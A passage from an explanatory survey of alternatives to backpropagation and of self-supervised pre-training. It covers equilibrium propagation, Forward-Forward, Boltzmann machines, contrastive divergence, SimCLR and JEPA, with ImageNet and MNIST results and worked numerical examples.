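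Other researchers then let the feedback weights learn their sizes as well. Weight Mirror, which Mohamed Akrout and colleagues published in 2019, learns these weights by sending noise through a layer, much like the noise-based method in the previous section. This use of noise is much easier than the shortcut above because it measures one layer's weights at a time instead of their effect on a distant loss. Al Mubasher and Awad report that with ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image network, Weight Mirror had an ImageNet error of 23.4%, compared with 22.9% for backpropagation. Product feedback alignment, a 2024 method, sends the error back through two sets of weights whose product comes to resemble the forward weights. On the smaller ResNet-18, its best version had an error of 30.7%, compared with 30.3% for backpropagation.

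*Reconstructing Backpropagation from Forward Fluctuations in Noise-modulated Neural Networks* (Ikemoto, 2026) applied this idea to a network whose units fire only when there is noise, so the noise needed to measure the weights is already there. The method came within two percentage points of backpropagation, but only on part of MNIST and with at most four hidden layers.

All these methods still compute an error at the output and pass it down layer by layer, so their success is evidence that approximate backpropagation scales, but it is not much evidence about whether other kinds of rules do.

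### A quarter of a million small objectives

Two months before Hinton presented Forward-Forward, Ren and colleagues published a paper that tried to do without any backward path between layers. Estimates are noisy when too many units share one loss, so they gave the network more losses. They divided an image network into four blocks by depth, 1,024 patches by position in the picture and 64 groups of units, and gave each combination its own loss, about a quarter of a million in all. Every loss measured the error in the network's guess at the class, but each was used to adjust only its own small group of units. The noise in any one estimate then came from dozens of units instead of millions.

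Without these local losses, learning from random nudges had an error of around 98% on ImageNet. Adding them and applying the nudges to activities reduced the error to 58.4%. On the same network, feedback alignment had an error of 94.6% and backpropagation 36.8%.

The researchers also tested a version that used the same local losses but calculated their gradients exactly, by backpropagation inside each block. Its error was 54.4%. So of the 21.6-point gap between the new method and ordinary backpropagation, about 17.6 points came from splitting up the objective and only 4 from the noise. Even with exact gradients, the local objectives gave poor results because each block learned to improve its own prediction, without any signal about what would help the blocks above it. Ren and colleagues found that this loss of accuracy grew as the problem became harder and more layers had to work together.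 Forward-Forward has the same weakness because it also uses local objectives.

The new method's disadvantage hardly showed on easier tests. On CIFAR-10 its error was 30.7%, compared with 33.6% for backpropagation. This probably doesn't mean it is a better learning rule. The test left out the usual cropping and flipping of images, which discourages memorising, and backpropagation fitted every training image perfectly, while the noisy method still got 19% of them wrong. Noise can help a little when a network is at risk of memorising its training data.

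The researchers also trained networks without labels, teaching them to give similar outputs for two altered copies of the same picture. On ImageNet, an ordinary classifier using the resulting features misclassified 73.2% of pictures after the new method and 55.7% after backpropagation. Backpropagation had also done better with labels.

### Equilibrium propagation reaches ImageNet

Equilibrium propagation, which Benjamin Scellier and Yoshua Bengio introduced in 2017, avoids the noise in another way. After the network settles on an answer, a slight push moves the output towards the target and the network settles again. Each weight then changes according to how the activity at its two ends has shifted. This works in networks where influence runs both ways with equal strength, because the shift that the output causes in a hidden unit then also shows how much that unit affects the output. Kendall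 (2026) points out in *Equilibrium Propagation and Hamiltonian Inference in the Diffusive Fitzhugh-Nagumo Model* that one push is enough for the whole network, so the noise doesn't grow with the number of weights.

The two-weight network can serve as an example if its activities are free to settle, as they were in prospective configuration. There the output was fixed at its target, but here it is only pushed toward the target with a strength of 0.01. The hidden activity moves from 1 to about 0.945. Dividing that shift by 0.01 gives −5.45, close to the −6 from backpropagation. With the input of 2, the estimated gradient of the first weight is 10.9, and the true value is 12. A push of the same strength away from the target gives 13.3, and averaging the two estimates gives 12.1, which cancels most of the error.

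For years this worked only on small problems. *Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation* (Kerjan, Høier and Scellier, June 2026) reported the first result on full-size ImageNet. Its ten-layer network had an error of 33.8%, compared with 32.4% for backpropagation. If an answer counts as right when the correct class is among the network's five best guesses, the errors were 13.2% and 12.2%. The network from Hinton's group that won the 2012 ImageNet contest had an error of 15.3% on that measure.

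Their smaller experiments suggest that the learning rule mattered less than other choices. On a version of ImageNet shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, changing the loss from squared error to the logarithm of the probability given to the right answer cut the error by about 11 points under both equilibrium propagation and backpropagation. Switching between the two rules changed it by at most 0.2 points. The choice of loss may also help explain why predictive coding networks had not moved beyond smaller tests. Researchers cannot choose a loss with the standard training method, which holds the output at its target, or with a later version, which moves the output only part of the way there. The later version did about as well as any other method on CIFAR-100, a test with small photographs in 100 classes, but clearly worse on the shrunken ImageNet.

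The network needs about as many settling steps as it has layers, and it settles twice for each batch, so training takes far more computation than backpropagation on the same chips. A version with a single push, randomly towards or away from the target, roughly halves the time and had an error of 34.7%. Kerjan and colleagues, who worked at the chip company Rain AI, want to train analog hardware that settles by its own physics. However, they ran everything on ordinary graphics chips, and they say it is unclear whether a predictive coding network could run efficiently on analog hardware. Their simulation also calculates the push on each layer through the forward weights of the layer above, so it relies on an exact model that an analog chip lacks.

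Tests with more realistic physics are still small. Kendall used equilibrium propagation to train a network of simulated neurons based on a standard model of how nerve cells fire. With five hidden layers, the network misclassified 2.8% of MNIST digits, about twice the error rate Hinton reported for Forward-Forward.

### Rules without a signal from the output

Hinton's published tests of Forward-Forward stopped at CIFAR-10. Some later versions for image networks divided each layer's units among the classes, so layers had to grow with the number of classes, which is impractical for ImageNet's 1,000. Gong, Staszewski and Xu (2025) removed this limit in *Adaptive Spatial Goodness Encoding* by calculating goodness from the pattern of activity across the image. They report the first successful use of Forward-Forward training on ImageNet, with 51.6% accuracy. Al Mubasher and Awad list only 26.2%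 for the same method, apparently from an earlier version of the paper. They compare this with the 76.2% that ResNet-50 reaches with backpropagation, but ResNet-50 is a different network, so some of the gap may come from the design.

Dendritic localised learning, a 2025 method, uses only signals available at a neuron and its dendrites. It has trained several kinds of network, including transformers, and its results are competitive with backpropagation on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and small subsets of ImageNet. Nobody had reported a result on the full ImageNet dataset by the time of the survey. Given the 2018 results, success on small tests is weak evidence that the method would work as well on larger problems.

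Spiking networks, whose units send brief pulses as neurons do, allow a cleaner comparison because researchers have trained similar units by very different rules. A pulse either happens or doesn't, so its slope is zero almost everywhere and ordinary backpropagation gets no signal through it. Researchers therefore substitute a smooth slope in the backward pass. A spiking transformer trained this way, with about 65 million weights, classifies 85.7% of ImageNet photographs correctly. The best-known result for spike-timing-dependent plasticity, a rule taken from real synapses, is 95% on MNIST. That network learned its features without labels, which is harder, but MNIST is still a far smaller problem than ImageNet.

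The table compares the results on full-size ImageNet. The errors are the share of test photographs the network got wrong with a single guess.

| Learning rule | What a lower layer learns from | Error | Error with backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight Mirror (reported by Al Mubasher and Awad) | Output error, through learned copies of the forward weights | 23.4% | 22.9% |
| Product feedback alignment (reported by Al Mubasher and Awad) | Output error, through weights that come to resemble the forward ones | 30.7% | 30.3% |
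| Equilibrium propagation (Kerjan and colleagues) | The effect of a push on the output | 33.8% | 32.4% |
| Forward-Forward variant (Gong and colleagues) | The layer's own goodness | 48.4% | 23.8%, on a different network |
| Random nudges with local losses (Ren and colleagues) | A noisy estimate of a local error | 58.4% | 36.8% |
| Feedback alignment (Bartunov and colleagues) | Output error, through fixed random weights | 93.1% | 71.4% |
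| Target propagation (Bartunov and colleagues) | A target worked back from the answer | 98.3% | 71.4% |

Rules whose weight changes are closest to backpropagation's lose the least accuracy. Having a backward pass is not enough, since feedback alignment has one and still fails. But a rule that copies backpropagation's gradient will only match its score, with no obvious way to beat it. *Learning in Deep Networks under Dale's Constraint* (Abel and Ullman, 2026) reports substantial gains over comparable networks on Tiny ImageNet, a cut-down version of ImageNet with 200 classes. However, its local rule gives exactly the same weight changes as backpropagation when the forward and feedback weights match, so the gains more likely come from the network design, which pairs each unit for positive signals with one for negative signals.

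### Weaker rules, the wrong chips or too little effort

The simplest explanation of the gap is that the other rules are worse. This is hard to dispute for random nudges, because their noise follows from the mathematics and tuning can't remove it. For rules with a separate objective in each layer, the best evidence is the comparison by Ren and colleagues. Local objectives still fell short when trained with exact gradients, so the fault lay in the objectives and not in the rule that changes the weights. Someone might still find better local objectives, and the improvement in Forward-Forward suggests there is room for them.

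Today's hardware may also favour backpropagation. AI chips are very good at multiplying large tables of numbers, and both passes of backpropagation consist mostly of such multiplications. The chips also process examples in batches and move data fast enough to make storing activities practical. The computer scientist Sara Hooker calls it a "hardware lottery" when a research idea wins because it suits the available machines, and Al Mubasher and Awad think backpropagation has partly won in this way. Rules in which each unit updates at its own time, using local information, leave most of such a chip idle.

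Hardware explains the alternatives' heavy use of memory and computation better than it explains their scores. Direct feedback alignment ran out of memory, equilibrium propagation has to simulate settling step by step, and Ren and colleagues had to write special code to make their local losses practical to compute. One version of predictive coding reproduces backpropagation's results on small tests but takes about 100 times as much computation. These demands slow experiments and make larger networks impractical. But the worst scores in the table come from networks that had finished training, and a slow chip doesn't make a finished network less accurate.

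Chips suited to some of these rules already exist, which also counts against hardware as the main cause. Intel's Loihi keeps memory and processing together, communicates by spikes and can change its own weights while running. On some problems it uses far less time and energy than ordinary processors. Yet engineers normally train large spiking networks on graphics chips, with an approximate form of backpropagation, and use chips like Loihi only to run the trained networks. They do this because no local rule works well enough to make training on chips like Loihi worthwhile.

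Lack of effort explains more of the early failures than it seemed to in 2018. Learned feedback weights cut the gap to backpropagation from more than 20 points to half a point in about a year, though on a different network. Equilibrium propagation reached full-size ImageNet nine years after it was first published. Predictive coding networks reached it in the same experiment, after Kerjan and colleagues replaced the standard way of perturbing the networks' output. Far fewer people work on these rules than on backpropagation, so they probably haven't found the best settings yet. But the effort so far has helped mostly by bringing the rules closer to the gradient, and it has done much less for rules that don't use an error signal from the output.

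Al Mubasher and Awad conclude that the largest demonstrations all use backpropagation or its close relatives. They would revise this if a strictly local rule, with comparable computing, matched backpropagation on full-size ImageNet or a GPT-type language model. Their literature search ended in June 2026 and missed the equilibrium propagation result, so their claim that the method had not reached full-size ImageNet is out of date. Their main conclusion holds, because the error in the equilibrium propagation network still spreads down from the output.

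Language models are the bigger gap in the evidence. Some researchers have fine-tuned them without a backward pass, by randomly perturbing the weights and comparing the losses. But fine-tuning starts from weights that backpropagation has already found and may need to change them in only a few useful directions, so noise in the estimated updates is less of a problem. Pre-training starts from random weights and lacks this advantage. The ResNet-50 that Weight Mirror trained has about 25 million weights, and a language model with a trillion weights is 40,000 times larger. The rules that failed on larger problems in 2018 had also looked sound on the much smaller networks used for MNIST.

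## Learning without labels from 1985 to 2012: Boltzmann machines and layer-by-layer training

In 2006 Hinton's group trained a network without backpropagation, and it classified MNIST digits slightly more accurately than the best general-purpose networks trained with backpropagation. Its lower layers learned their first features without labels. The method grew out of the Boltzmann machine, the kind of network Hinton had worked on in the early 1980s before he came round to backpropagation. For about five years the method helped researchers train deep networks. They dropped it after finding that backpropagation worked without it when they had plenty of labels.

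### Energy and noise

A Boltzmann machine consists of units that are either on (1) or off (0), joined by weights that act equally in both directions. It builds on a network that John Hopfield, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics with Hinton, proposed in 1982 as a model of memory. In his Nobel lecture, *Boltzmann Machines*, Hinton (2024) defined the goodness of a pattern of activity as the sum of the weights between all pairs of units that are on. The energy is minus the goodness. Three units joined by weights of 3, 3 and −1 have a goodness of 5 and an energy of −5 when they are all on.

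In Hopfield's network, a unit turns on if its total input is positive and off if it is negative. These updates never raise the energy, so the network settles into a pattern where switching any single unit would not lower the energy further. Hopfield proposed storing memories as such patterns. Given part of a memory, the network fills in the rest as it settles.

Hinton and Terry Sejnowski, a former student of Hopfield's, wanted the network to interpret its input. They divided the units into visible ones, which hold an input such as the pixels of an image, and hidden ones, which represent its causes. Hinton's example is a line drawing of a cube. Each line could depict many edges in three dimensions, so it excites many edge units. Those units inhibit one another because a viewer can see only one of the edges at a time, while units for edges that meet in depth excite one another. With the right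 weights, the lowest-energy patterns represent the two ways people see the cube.

A network that only ever lowers its energy can get stuck in a poor interpretation, so the units of a Boltzmann machine are random. Each unit turns on with a probability given by the logistic function of its total input, which is 0.88 for an input of 2, 0.5 for 0 and 0.12 for −2. The energy therefore sometimes rises, which lets the network escape. If the network runs for long enough, it reaches thermal equilibrium, where the units keep changing but the probability of each pattern stays fixed and depends only on that pattern's energy. A pattern is about 2.7 times as likely as one whose energy is higher by 1.

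### Learning from two sets of correlations

Suppose a machine has just two pixels, joined by one weight that starts at 0. In the training images the pixels always match: both are on in half the images and both are off in the rest. Left to run freely, the machine produces all four possible patterns equally often, so both pixels are on a quarter of the time. The learning rule compares these two frequencies:

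weight change = learning rate × (how often both units are on with the data − how often both are on when the machine runs freely)

The difference is 0.5 − 0.25, so the weight rises. When it reaches 1, the machine turns both pixels on 48% of the time, and the weight is rising much more slowly. It stops at about 1.10, where the two frequencies are equal. The machine still produces mismatched pixels a third of the time because it has only one number to adjust. If each pixel also had a bias, which a similar rule can adjust, the machine could eliminate nearly all the mismatches.

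The same rule trains the weights of hidden units. In what Hinton calls the wake phase, an image fixes the visible units, the hidden units settle, and the weight between any two units that are on together goes up a little. In the sleep phase, all the units update freely, and the weight between any two that are on together goes down a little. Hinton points out that, on average, these changes follow the gradient of the log probability that the machine gives to its data. So the Boltzmann machine also learns by small steps along a gradient, but it needs no backward pass and no labels. Each weight's update depends only on how often the two units it connects are on together in each phase. The difference between those two frequencies contains all the information about the other weights that the update requires.

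Hinton recalled in the lecture that he and Sejnowski were sure the brain must work this way, and expected a Nobel Prize in medicine for the idea. But a big network takes a long time to reach equilibrium, especially when its weights are large. If the weight between the two pixels were 10, a pixel whose partner was on would turn off only about once in 22,000 updates. The machine would have to run for a very long time before its frequencies were reliable, and it has to be run again to get new ones after every change to the weights.

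### The restricted machine and its shortcut

Seventeen years later, Hinton realised that learning is much faster in a restricted Boltzmann machine, which has no connections between hidden units or between visible units. When the visible units are set to an image, each hidden unit depends only on the pixels, so updating all the hidden units once, in parallel, reaches equilibrium. The sleep phase would still take many rounds of updating the two layers in turn, but Hinton's shortcut, contrastive divergence, stops after one round.

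Take a machine with two pixels, one hidden unit and no biases. The weights from the pixels to the hidden unit are 2 and −1, the learning rate is 0.1, and both pixels are on in the training image.

1. The hidden unit receives 2 − 1 = 1, so it turns on with probability 0.73. Suppose it does.
2. The pixels now update from the hidden unit alone. The first receives 2 and turns on with probability 0.88, and the second receives −1 and turns on with probability 0.27. Suppose the first comes on and the second doesn't. This pattern is the machine's reconstruction of the image.
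3. The hidden unit updates again. It receives 2 and turns on with probability 0.88. Suppose it does.
4. The first pixel and the hidden unit were on together with both the image and the reconstruction, so their weight stays at 2. The second pixel and the hidden unit were on together only with the image, so their weight rises by 0.1 × (1 − 0), from −1 to −0.9.

The next time the hidden unit is on, the second pixel will come on with probability 0.29 instead of 0.27. Each step depends on chance, but over many images the changes make the reconstructions more like the data. The target is the image itself, as in an autoencoder.

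Contrastive divergence doesn't follow the exact gradient. *A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets* (Hinton, Osindero and Teh, 2006) explains that it ignores how changing the weights would alter the reconstructions. But according to *Why Does Unsupervised Pre-training Help Deep Learning?* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2010), the estimate very often has the same sign as the true gradient. A roughly correct direction is enough for learning, as it is with sign-matched feedback.

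### Stacking the layers

A single hidden layer can learn to detect simple features such as pen strokes, but recognising objects or words takes features built out of other features. Contrastive divergence fails when applied directly to a network with many layers, because the network takes far too long to settle even when the image is fixed. Hinton and colleagues instead trained one layer at a time. They trained a restricted Boltzmann machine on the images, froze its weights, and used its hidden units' responses to each image as the data for a second machine, then repeated the process for each further layer. They proved that if each machine learns exactly, adding a layer never reduces a lower bound on the probability the whole network gives to the data. The guarantee doesn't hold for contrastive divergence, which is only approximate, so the case for the method rested on how well it worked.

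Their network, a deep belief network, took 784 pixels as input and had two layers of 500 hidden units and a top layer of 2,000, with about 1.7 million weights. The first two layers learned without labels. To train the top layer, the researchers placed ten label units beside the 500 units below it, so that it learned which features go with which digit. At this point, after a few hours of computing per layer, the network misread 2.49% of the test digits.

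Fine-tuning then let the layers adjust to one another. On an upward pass, the network inferred features from an image and adjusted the weights that generate the image from those features. On a downward pass, it generated an image and adjusted the weights that infer features. Both adjustments were local. After about a week of training in all, the network's error rate was 1.25%.

The best competing method was the support vector machine. Hinton called it "a very clever type of perceptron" in tutorial slides on the University of Toronto website, because it uses a fixed rule to turn each training example into a feature instead of learning features.

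| Method | Error on MNIST |
|---|---|
| *Without knowing which pixels are neighbours* | |
| Deep belief network | 1.25% |
| Support vector machine | 1.4% |
| Backpropagation, best result | 1.51% |
| Backpropagation with squared error | 2.95% |
| *With knowledge of the image's layout* | |
| Backpropagation, convolutional network | 0.95% |
| Backpropagation, convolutional network, with distorted extra images | 0.4% |

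The deep belief network narrowly beat the support vector machine, making 125 mistakes on the 10,000 test digits against about 140. When the researchers left the network running for another six weeks, its error rate varied between 1.12% and 1.31%, so a gap of about 15 digits could be partly luck. Backpropagation did much better than the deep belief network when it trained networks designed around the layout of the image. Hinton and colleagues saw no obvious reason why their method couldn't use the same techniques, but they hadn't yet done so.

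Even so, 1.25% is a lower error rate than the 1.36% that Hinton reported for Forward-Forward sixteen years later. The result does not show that learning without labels reduces the number of labels needed, because the final network trained on all 60,000 labels, which were also available to the backpropagation networks.

### Why pre-training helped

Most researchers instead copied the stack's weights into an ordinary network, added a layer of output units for the labels, and fine-tuned everything by backpropagation, so the Boltzmann machines supplied only the starting weights. According to Hinton, his laboratory and those of Bengio and LeCun worked this way between 2006 and 2011. In 2009 his students George Dahl and Abdel-rahman Mohamed used this approach to beat existing methods at recognising fragments of speech, and by 2012 Google was using a system of this kind on Android phones.

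Nobody was sure why pre-training worked, so Erhan and colleagues trained networks on MNIST from up to 400 different random starts, with and without it. In networks with two hidden layers, pre-training cut the average error from 1.77% to 1.37%. The error kept falling up to four layers when they used pre-training. Without it, the error rose as they added layers beyond the second, and they couldn't get networks with five hidden layers to train properly.

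The size of the pre-trained weights accounts for at most about a fifth of the gain from pre-training. The researchers tested this by giving new networks random weights drawn from the same distribution of values as the pre-trained ones. The two-layer networks then had an error of 1.69%.

Pre-training mainly improved generalisation. A more popular explanation was that it helps gradient descent to find a lower training loss, but in the deeper networks it led to a higher training loss and better results on new digits. When two networks had the same training loss, the pre-trained one had the lower test loss. Pre-training helped large networks and hurt small ones, which makes sense if a small layer fills up with features that describe the images well but have little to do with the labels.

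Methods that improve generalisation usually help less as the training set grows, because a network with enough examples is less likely to fit chance patterns in them. Erhan and colleagues tested whether this holds for pre-training, using an almost unlimited supply of distorted MNIST digits. Some networks learned from 10 million labelled examples, while others spent the first 2.5 million steps on pre-training and had labels only for the remaining 7.5 million. The pre-trained networks still performed better at the end, although they had seen fewer labels.

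The researchers proposed that early examples steer the weights into a region that gradient descent then never leaves. In support, they found that replacing the first million examples with different ones changed the finished network more than replacing a million from the middle of training. Pre-training made the outcome less sensitive to which examples came first.

They also pre-trained some networks with denoising autoencoders, which learn to restore images that have had some pixels blanked out. The results were much the same as with Boltzmann machines, though the three-layer autoencoder networks did better on the unlimited digits. This is good evidence that the gain came from learning the structure of the images, whatever the learning rule, but it doesn't help anyone looking for a replacement for backpropagation.

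### The 2012 network that did without it

Hinton's group won the 2012 ImageNet contest with a network that had eight layers of weights and no layer-by-layer pre-training. Its five-guess error was 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton credit a combination of changes for this result in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017), a reprint of the 2012 paper with a new prologue.

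One was the rectified linear unit. The networks in Erhan's study used logistic units, whose slope is never more than 0.25. The backward pass multiplies the signal by the slope at every layer, so five layers shrink it to at most a thousandth of its size, before counting the weights. A rectified linear unit has a slope of 1 when its input is positive, so its slope doesn't shrink the signal. In a test on CIFAR-10, a four-layer network with rectified units reached a training error of 25% six times as fast as one with tanh units, which flatten out at both ends as logistic units do.

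Until shortly before Krizhevsky and colleagues trained their network, collections of labelled photographs had held tens of thousands of images. ImageNet's makers paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to label millions. Krizhevsky and colleagues trained on 1.2 million of these and created more examples by cropping and mirroring each photograph, without which the network would have memorised far too much. Graphics processors made this amount of training possible, and it took five to six days on two of them.

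Even so, Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote that object recognition "cannot be specified even by a dataset as large as ImageNet", so the network also needed prior knowledge. They built this knowledge into the design by sharing weights across positions in the picture. Unlabelled photographs could also have supplied it.

The 2012 result is strong evidence that a deep network with a million labels and a suitable design doesn't need pre-training. It is much less informative about networks with ten thousand labels, where unlabelled data should help most. But researchers had valued pre-training largely because it made deep networks trainable at all, and they soon stopped stacking Boltzmann machines.

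The prologue applies the same lesson to the neural networks of the 1980s, whose disappointing results had led many researchers to conclude that deep networks were too hard to train from random weights. Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote that, with hindsight, the 1980s networks "needed far more labeled data and hugely more computation". This was an awkward admission for Hinton, who had spent much of the intervening time on ways to learn without labels.

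Hinton still thought unlabelled data was useful, and maintained in his Nobel lecture that a pre-trained network needs "far fewer labeled images". Pre-training matters when labels are scarce, even though a network with enough labels can do without it.

In their 2021 Turing lecture, *Deep Learning for AI*, Bengio, LeCun and Hinton distinguished the two effects of pre-training that Erhan and colleagues had tried to separate. Pre-training's help with optimisation was historically important because it overturned the belief that deep networks were hard to train. It became much less relevant once researchers had rectified units and residual connections, which let signals skip layers. The effect on generalisation "has proved to be very important", above all for language models, which can pre-train on huge amounts of text.

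### What Hinton still hopes for from sleep

In his Nobel lecture, Hinton called stacked Boltzmann machines "historical enzymes" because they convinced researchers who had believed deep networks would never work that they could, and after that nobody needed the Boltzmann machines.

Hinton made an exception for the sleep phase, saying there was still "a lot of mileage" in using unlearning during sleep to avoid the backward pass. The units in a Boltzmann machine behave the same way in the wake and sleep phases, and only the sign of the weight change differs, so a brain that learned like this would need no separate error signal. He was optimistic that when people understand how the brain learns, unlearning during sleep would be part of the answer.

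The lecture offered no evidence from sleeping brains, and the idea has a problem with timing. The learning rule depends on subtracting one frequency from another while the weights stay nearly the same. Suppose the two-pixel machine has reached its correct weight of 1.10 and then goes through 100 waking updates without sleep, at a learning rate of 0.1. Each update adds 0.05 on average, so the weight ends at about 6.1, and the machine would then turn both pixels on 99% of the time instead of half the time. To avoid this, a brain would have to make very small changes during the day or do some of its unlearning while awake.

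## How far unlabelled data has replaced labels since 2018

After 2012 most vision researchers had plenty of labels and stopped pre-training on unlabelled data. Researchers resumed the practice on a much larger scale, in language in 2018 and in vision about two years later. Backpropagation trains all the models behind this return, although Hinton had suspected in 2017 that unsupervised learning would mean getting rid of it. The models' designers chose new objectives and took the targets from the data, which largely met his complaint about labels without a new learning rule.

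### Predicting the next word or a hidden one

A language model can learn by predicting the next word in a text or a word that has been hidden. BERT, a network that Google researchers released in 2018, learned from hidden words. The computer hid about 15% of the words in a passage, and the network gave every word in its vocabulary a probability of filling each gap.

In the sentence "She poured water from the jug into the glass until the ___ was full", a model that reads from left to right has to predict the missing word before it reaches "full". It might give "glass" and "jug" a probability of 0.4 each, for a loss of 0.92. A model that sees both sides of the gap might give "glass" 0.9, for a loss of 0.11. If the last word were "empty", the right answer would be "jug". The left-to-right model can learn the same relationship two words later, when it has to predict "full" after "until the glass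 was" or "empty" after "until the jug was". Both models predict better if they have learned that pouring empties one container and fills another.

Next-word prediction provides about 1,000 training targets from a 1,000-word passage, while hiding 15% of the words provides 150. A next-word model can also write by adding one word at a time, which is why chatbots use this method.

When a model predicts a word from a finite vocabulary, it can raise the probability of the right word and lower the probability of every wrong one. Images and video have too many wrong answers for this, and *Deep Learning for AI* describes choosing useful wrong answers as the key difficulty.

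### Learning which pictures belong together

Contrastive learning takes its wrong answers from the other pictures in the batch. Hinton had worked on a related idea with Suzanna Becker in 1992, and he was one of the four researchers who made it simple and effective for photographs. Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, called their method SimCLR. It works like this:

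1. The computer draws a batch of, say, 4,096 photographs and makes two altered copies of each, by cropping at random, distorting the colours and blurring.
2. A network turns each copy into a list of 2,048 numbers, and a small extra network shortens the list to 128.
3. The computer measures how similar each copy's short list is to every other copy's. The measure is 1 if two lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.
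4. It divides the similarities by a constant called the temperature and turns them into probabilities, as a classifier does with its outputs. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability on the copy's partner, the other copy of the same photograph.

Suppose one copy comes from a photograph of a dog, and the batch contains its partner and two negatives, a wolf and a bus. The temperature is 0.5.

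| | Similarity | Divided by 0.5 | Exponential | Probability | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner (same dog) | 0.8 | 1.6 | 4.95 | 0.52 | −0.48 |
| Wolf | 0.6 | 1.2 | 3.32 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Bus | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.22 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

Each probability is its exponential divided by the total, 9.49, and the loss is −ln(0.52), or about 0.65. The errors are again the predicted values minus the actual ones, as they would be if a person had labelled the photograph. Backpropagation then makes the dog's two copies more alike and makes the wolf and the bus less like the dog.

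A lower temperature concentrates the push on the hardest negative. At 0.1 the probabilities become 0.88, 0.12 and 0.001, so the network learns almost nothing from the bus. Features trained at a temperature of 0.1 reached 64.4% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 60.7% at 0.5 and 59.7% at 0.05.

With 4,096 photographs and two copies of each, every copy has one partner and 8,190 negatives. Some of these are bad negatives, because for a photograph of a dog, other dogs count as wrong answers. But ImageNet has a thousand classes, so usually only about 8 of the 8,190 would be of the same class.

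Picking a photograph's partner out of 8,191 candidates conveys at most 13 bits, not much more than the 10 bits of an ImageNet label. This weakens the argument that labels fail because they carry so little information. The advantages here are that the computer can make new pairs without human labelling, and that telling every photograph from every other takes more varied features than sorting them into a thousand classes.

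The choice of alterations is a form of human input. With cropping alone, two pieces of one photograph usually have a similar mix of colours, so the network can match them by colour without learning about shapes. Distorting the colours prevents this. Stronger distortion raised SimCLR's accuracy from 59.6% to 63.2%, but lowered the accuracy of a network trained with labels from 77.0% to 75.7%. The network also learns to ignore whatever the alterations change. When the researchers added rotation, they could work out how far a picture had been turned 67.6% of the time from the long list and 25.6% of the time from the short one, where guessing would give 25%. They therefore discard the small extra network after pre-training and use the long list.

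### ImageNet with a hundredth of the labels

The SimCLR group pre-trained a network on the ImageNet photographs without labels, then fine-tuned it on 1% of the labels, about 13 for each class. The right class was missing from its five best guesses 14.2% of the time. The network from Hinton's group that won the 2012 ImageNet contest had an error of 15.3% on the same measure after training with all the labels, but it was much smaller, with 60 million weights against 375 million.

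A few months later, Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *Big Self-Supervised Models are Strong Semi-Supervised Learners*, a paper of which Hinton is also an author, measured how many labels pre-training saves. These are the shares of test photographs that a network got right with a single guess:

| Network and training | 1% of labels | 10% of labels | All labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, labels only | 12.3% | 52.0% | 76.6% |
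| ResNet-50, pre-trained, then fine-tuned | 57.9% | 68.4% | 76.3% |
| ResNet-50, taught by a larger pre-trained network | 73.9% | 77.5% | |
| 795 million weights, labels only | | | 80.5% |
| 795 million weights, pre-trained, then fine-tuned | 74.9% | 80.1% | 83.1% |

The gain is very large when few labels are available, but it disappears for the small network when all the labels are used. The labels-only figures for 1% and 10% exaggerate the gap somewhat, because they come from training without the extra techniques that help when labels are scarce.

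Network size mattered more than the old worry about having more weights than data would suggest. With 1% of the labels, the largest pre-trained network scored 17 points higher than the smallest. When the networks were trained only on labels, using all of them, the gap was only about 4 points.

The third row shows a second use of unlabelled photographs. A large network is fine-tuned on the few labels, and a small one is then trained to match its outputs on all the photographs, a method called distillation. In one test this raised the small network's accuracy from 12.3% to 68.9%, compared with 70.6% for the large network, although the small network was not trained directly on any human labels. With this method, a ResNet-50 with a tenth of the labels slightly beat one trained in the standard way on all of them.

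Pre-training took more computing than the standard training with labels, with 800 passes through the photographs instead of 90. The researchers also used photographs that people had already collected to illustrate a thousand classes, which are much easier to learn from than arbitrary photographs from the web.

Pre-training on unlabelled data is still useful where labelling needs experts. *IFC-SSL-Bench* (2026) tested it on microscope images of cells, using the F1 score, which penalises both missed cells and false alarms. With very few labelled cells, the best network trained only on labels scored 35.4%, while a classifier on top of a pre-trained network scored 47.4%, which is still too low for clinical use.

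### Predicting representations instead of pixels

LeCun's joint-embedding models (JEPA) need no negative examples. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) describe how V-JEPA 2, which Meta released when LeCun was still its chief AI scientist, learns from video.

The computer cuts a clip into small blocks, each 16 by 16 pixels and two frames long, and hides some of them. An encoder network turns the visible blocks into lists of numbers, which are the representation. A predictor network takes these lists and markers showing where the hidden blocks were, and predicts the lists for the hidden blocks. A second encoder processes the whole clip and supplies the target lists. The loss is the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and target lists. If the prediction for a block is (0.5, 0.2) and the target is (0.7, 0.1), the block contributes 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3.

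The encoder can lower this loss by leaving out of its lists unpredictable details, such as the exact position of each leaf on a tree. But it could also reduce the loss to zero by giving every block of every clip the same list, and the network would then have learned nothing.

To prevent this collapse, backpropagation adjusts only the first encoder and the predictor. The second encoder's weights are a slow running average of the first's. If the average keeps 99.9% of its old value at each step and a weight in the first encoder jumps from 0.5 to 0.6, the matching weight in the second encoder moves only from 0.5 to 0.5001. The two encoders therefore can't quickly converge on the same uninformative output, though the loss itself doesn't rule this out.

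Other groups prevent collapse differently. Meta's JEP-AV model learns from video with sound by sorting each half-second into learned categories, with a penalty if everything ends up in one category (Villar-Corrales, Rust and colleagues, 2026, *Predicting Sight and Sound for Audio-Visual Perception, World Modeling and Intuitive Physics*). In the Apple paper *Rethinking JEPA*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) first train the second encoder by predicting pixels, then freeze it. A frozen target can't collapse, and they report better results than earlier methods on video tests. Pixel prediction, which LeCun considers a dead end for video, seems good enough to produce the target, even if it isn't the best way to train the final model.

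### Results against captions and labels in 2025 and 2026

The strongest rivals to label-free vision models learn from captions. They also use contrastive learning, but they match each photograph to the text published with it. A caption falls between a label and unlabelled data, because a person wrote it, but not to train a model. Two of the best of these models, Google's SigLIP 2 and Meta's Perception Encoder, each learned from more than 40 billion pairs of pictures and text.

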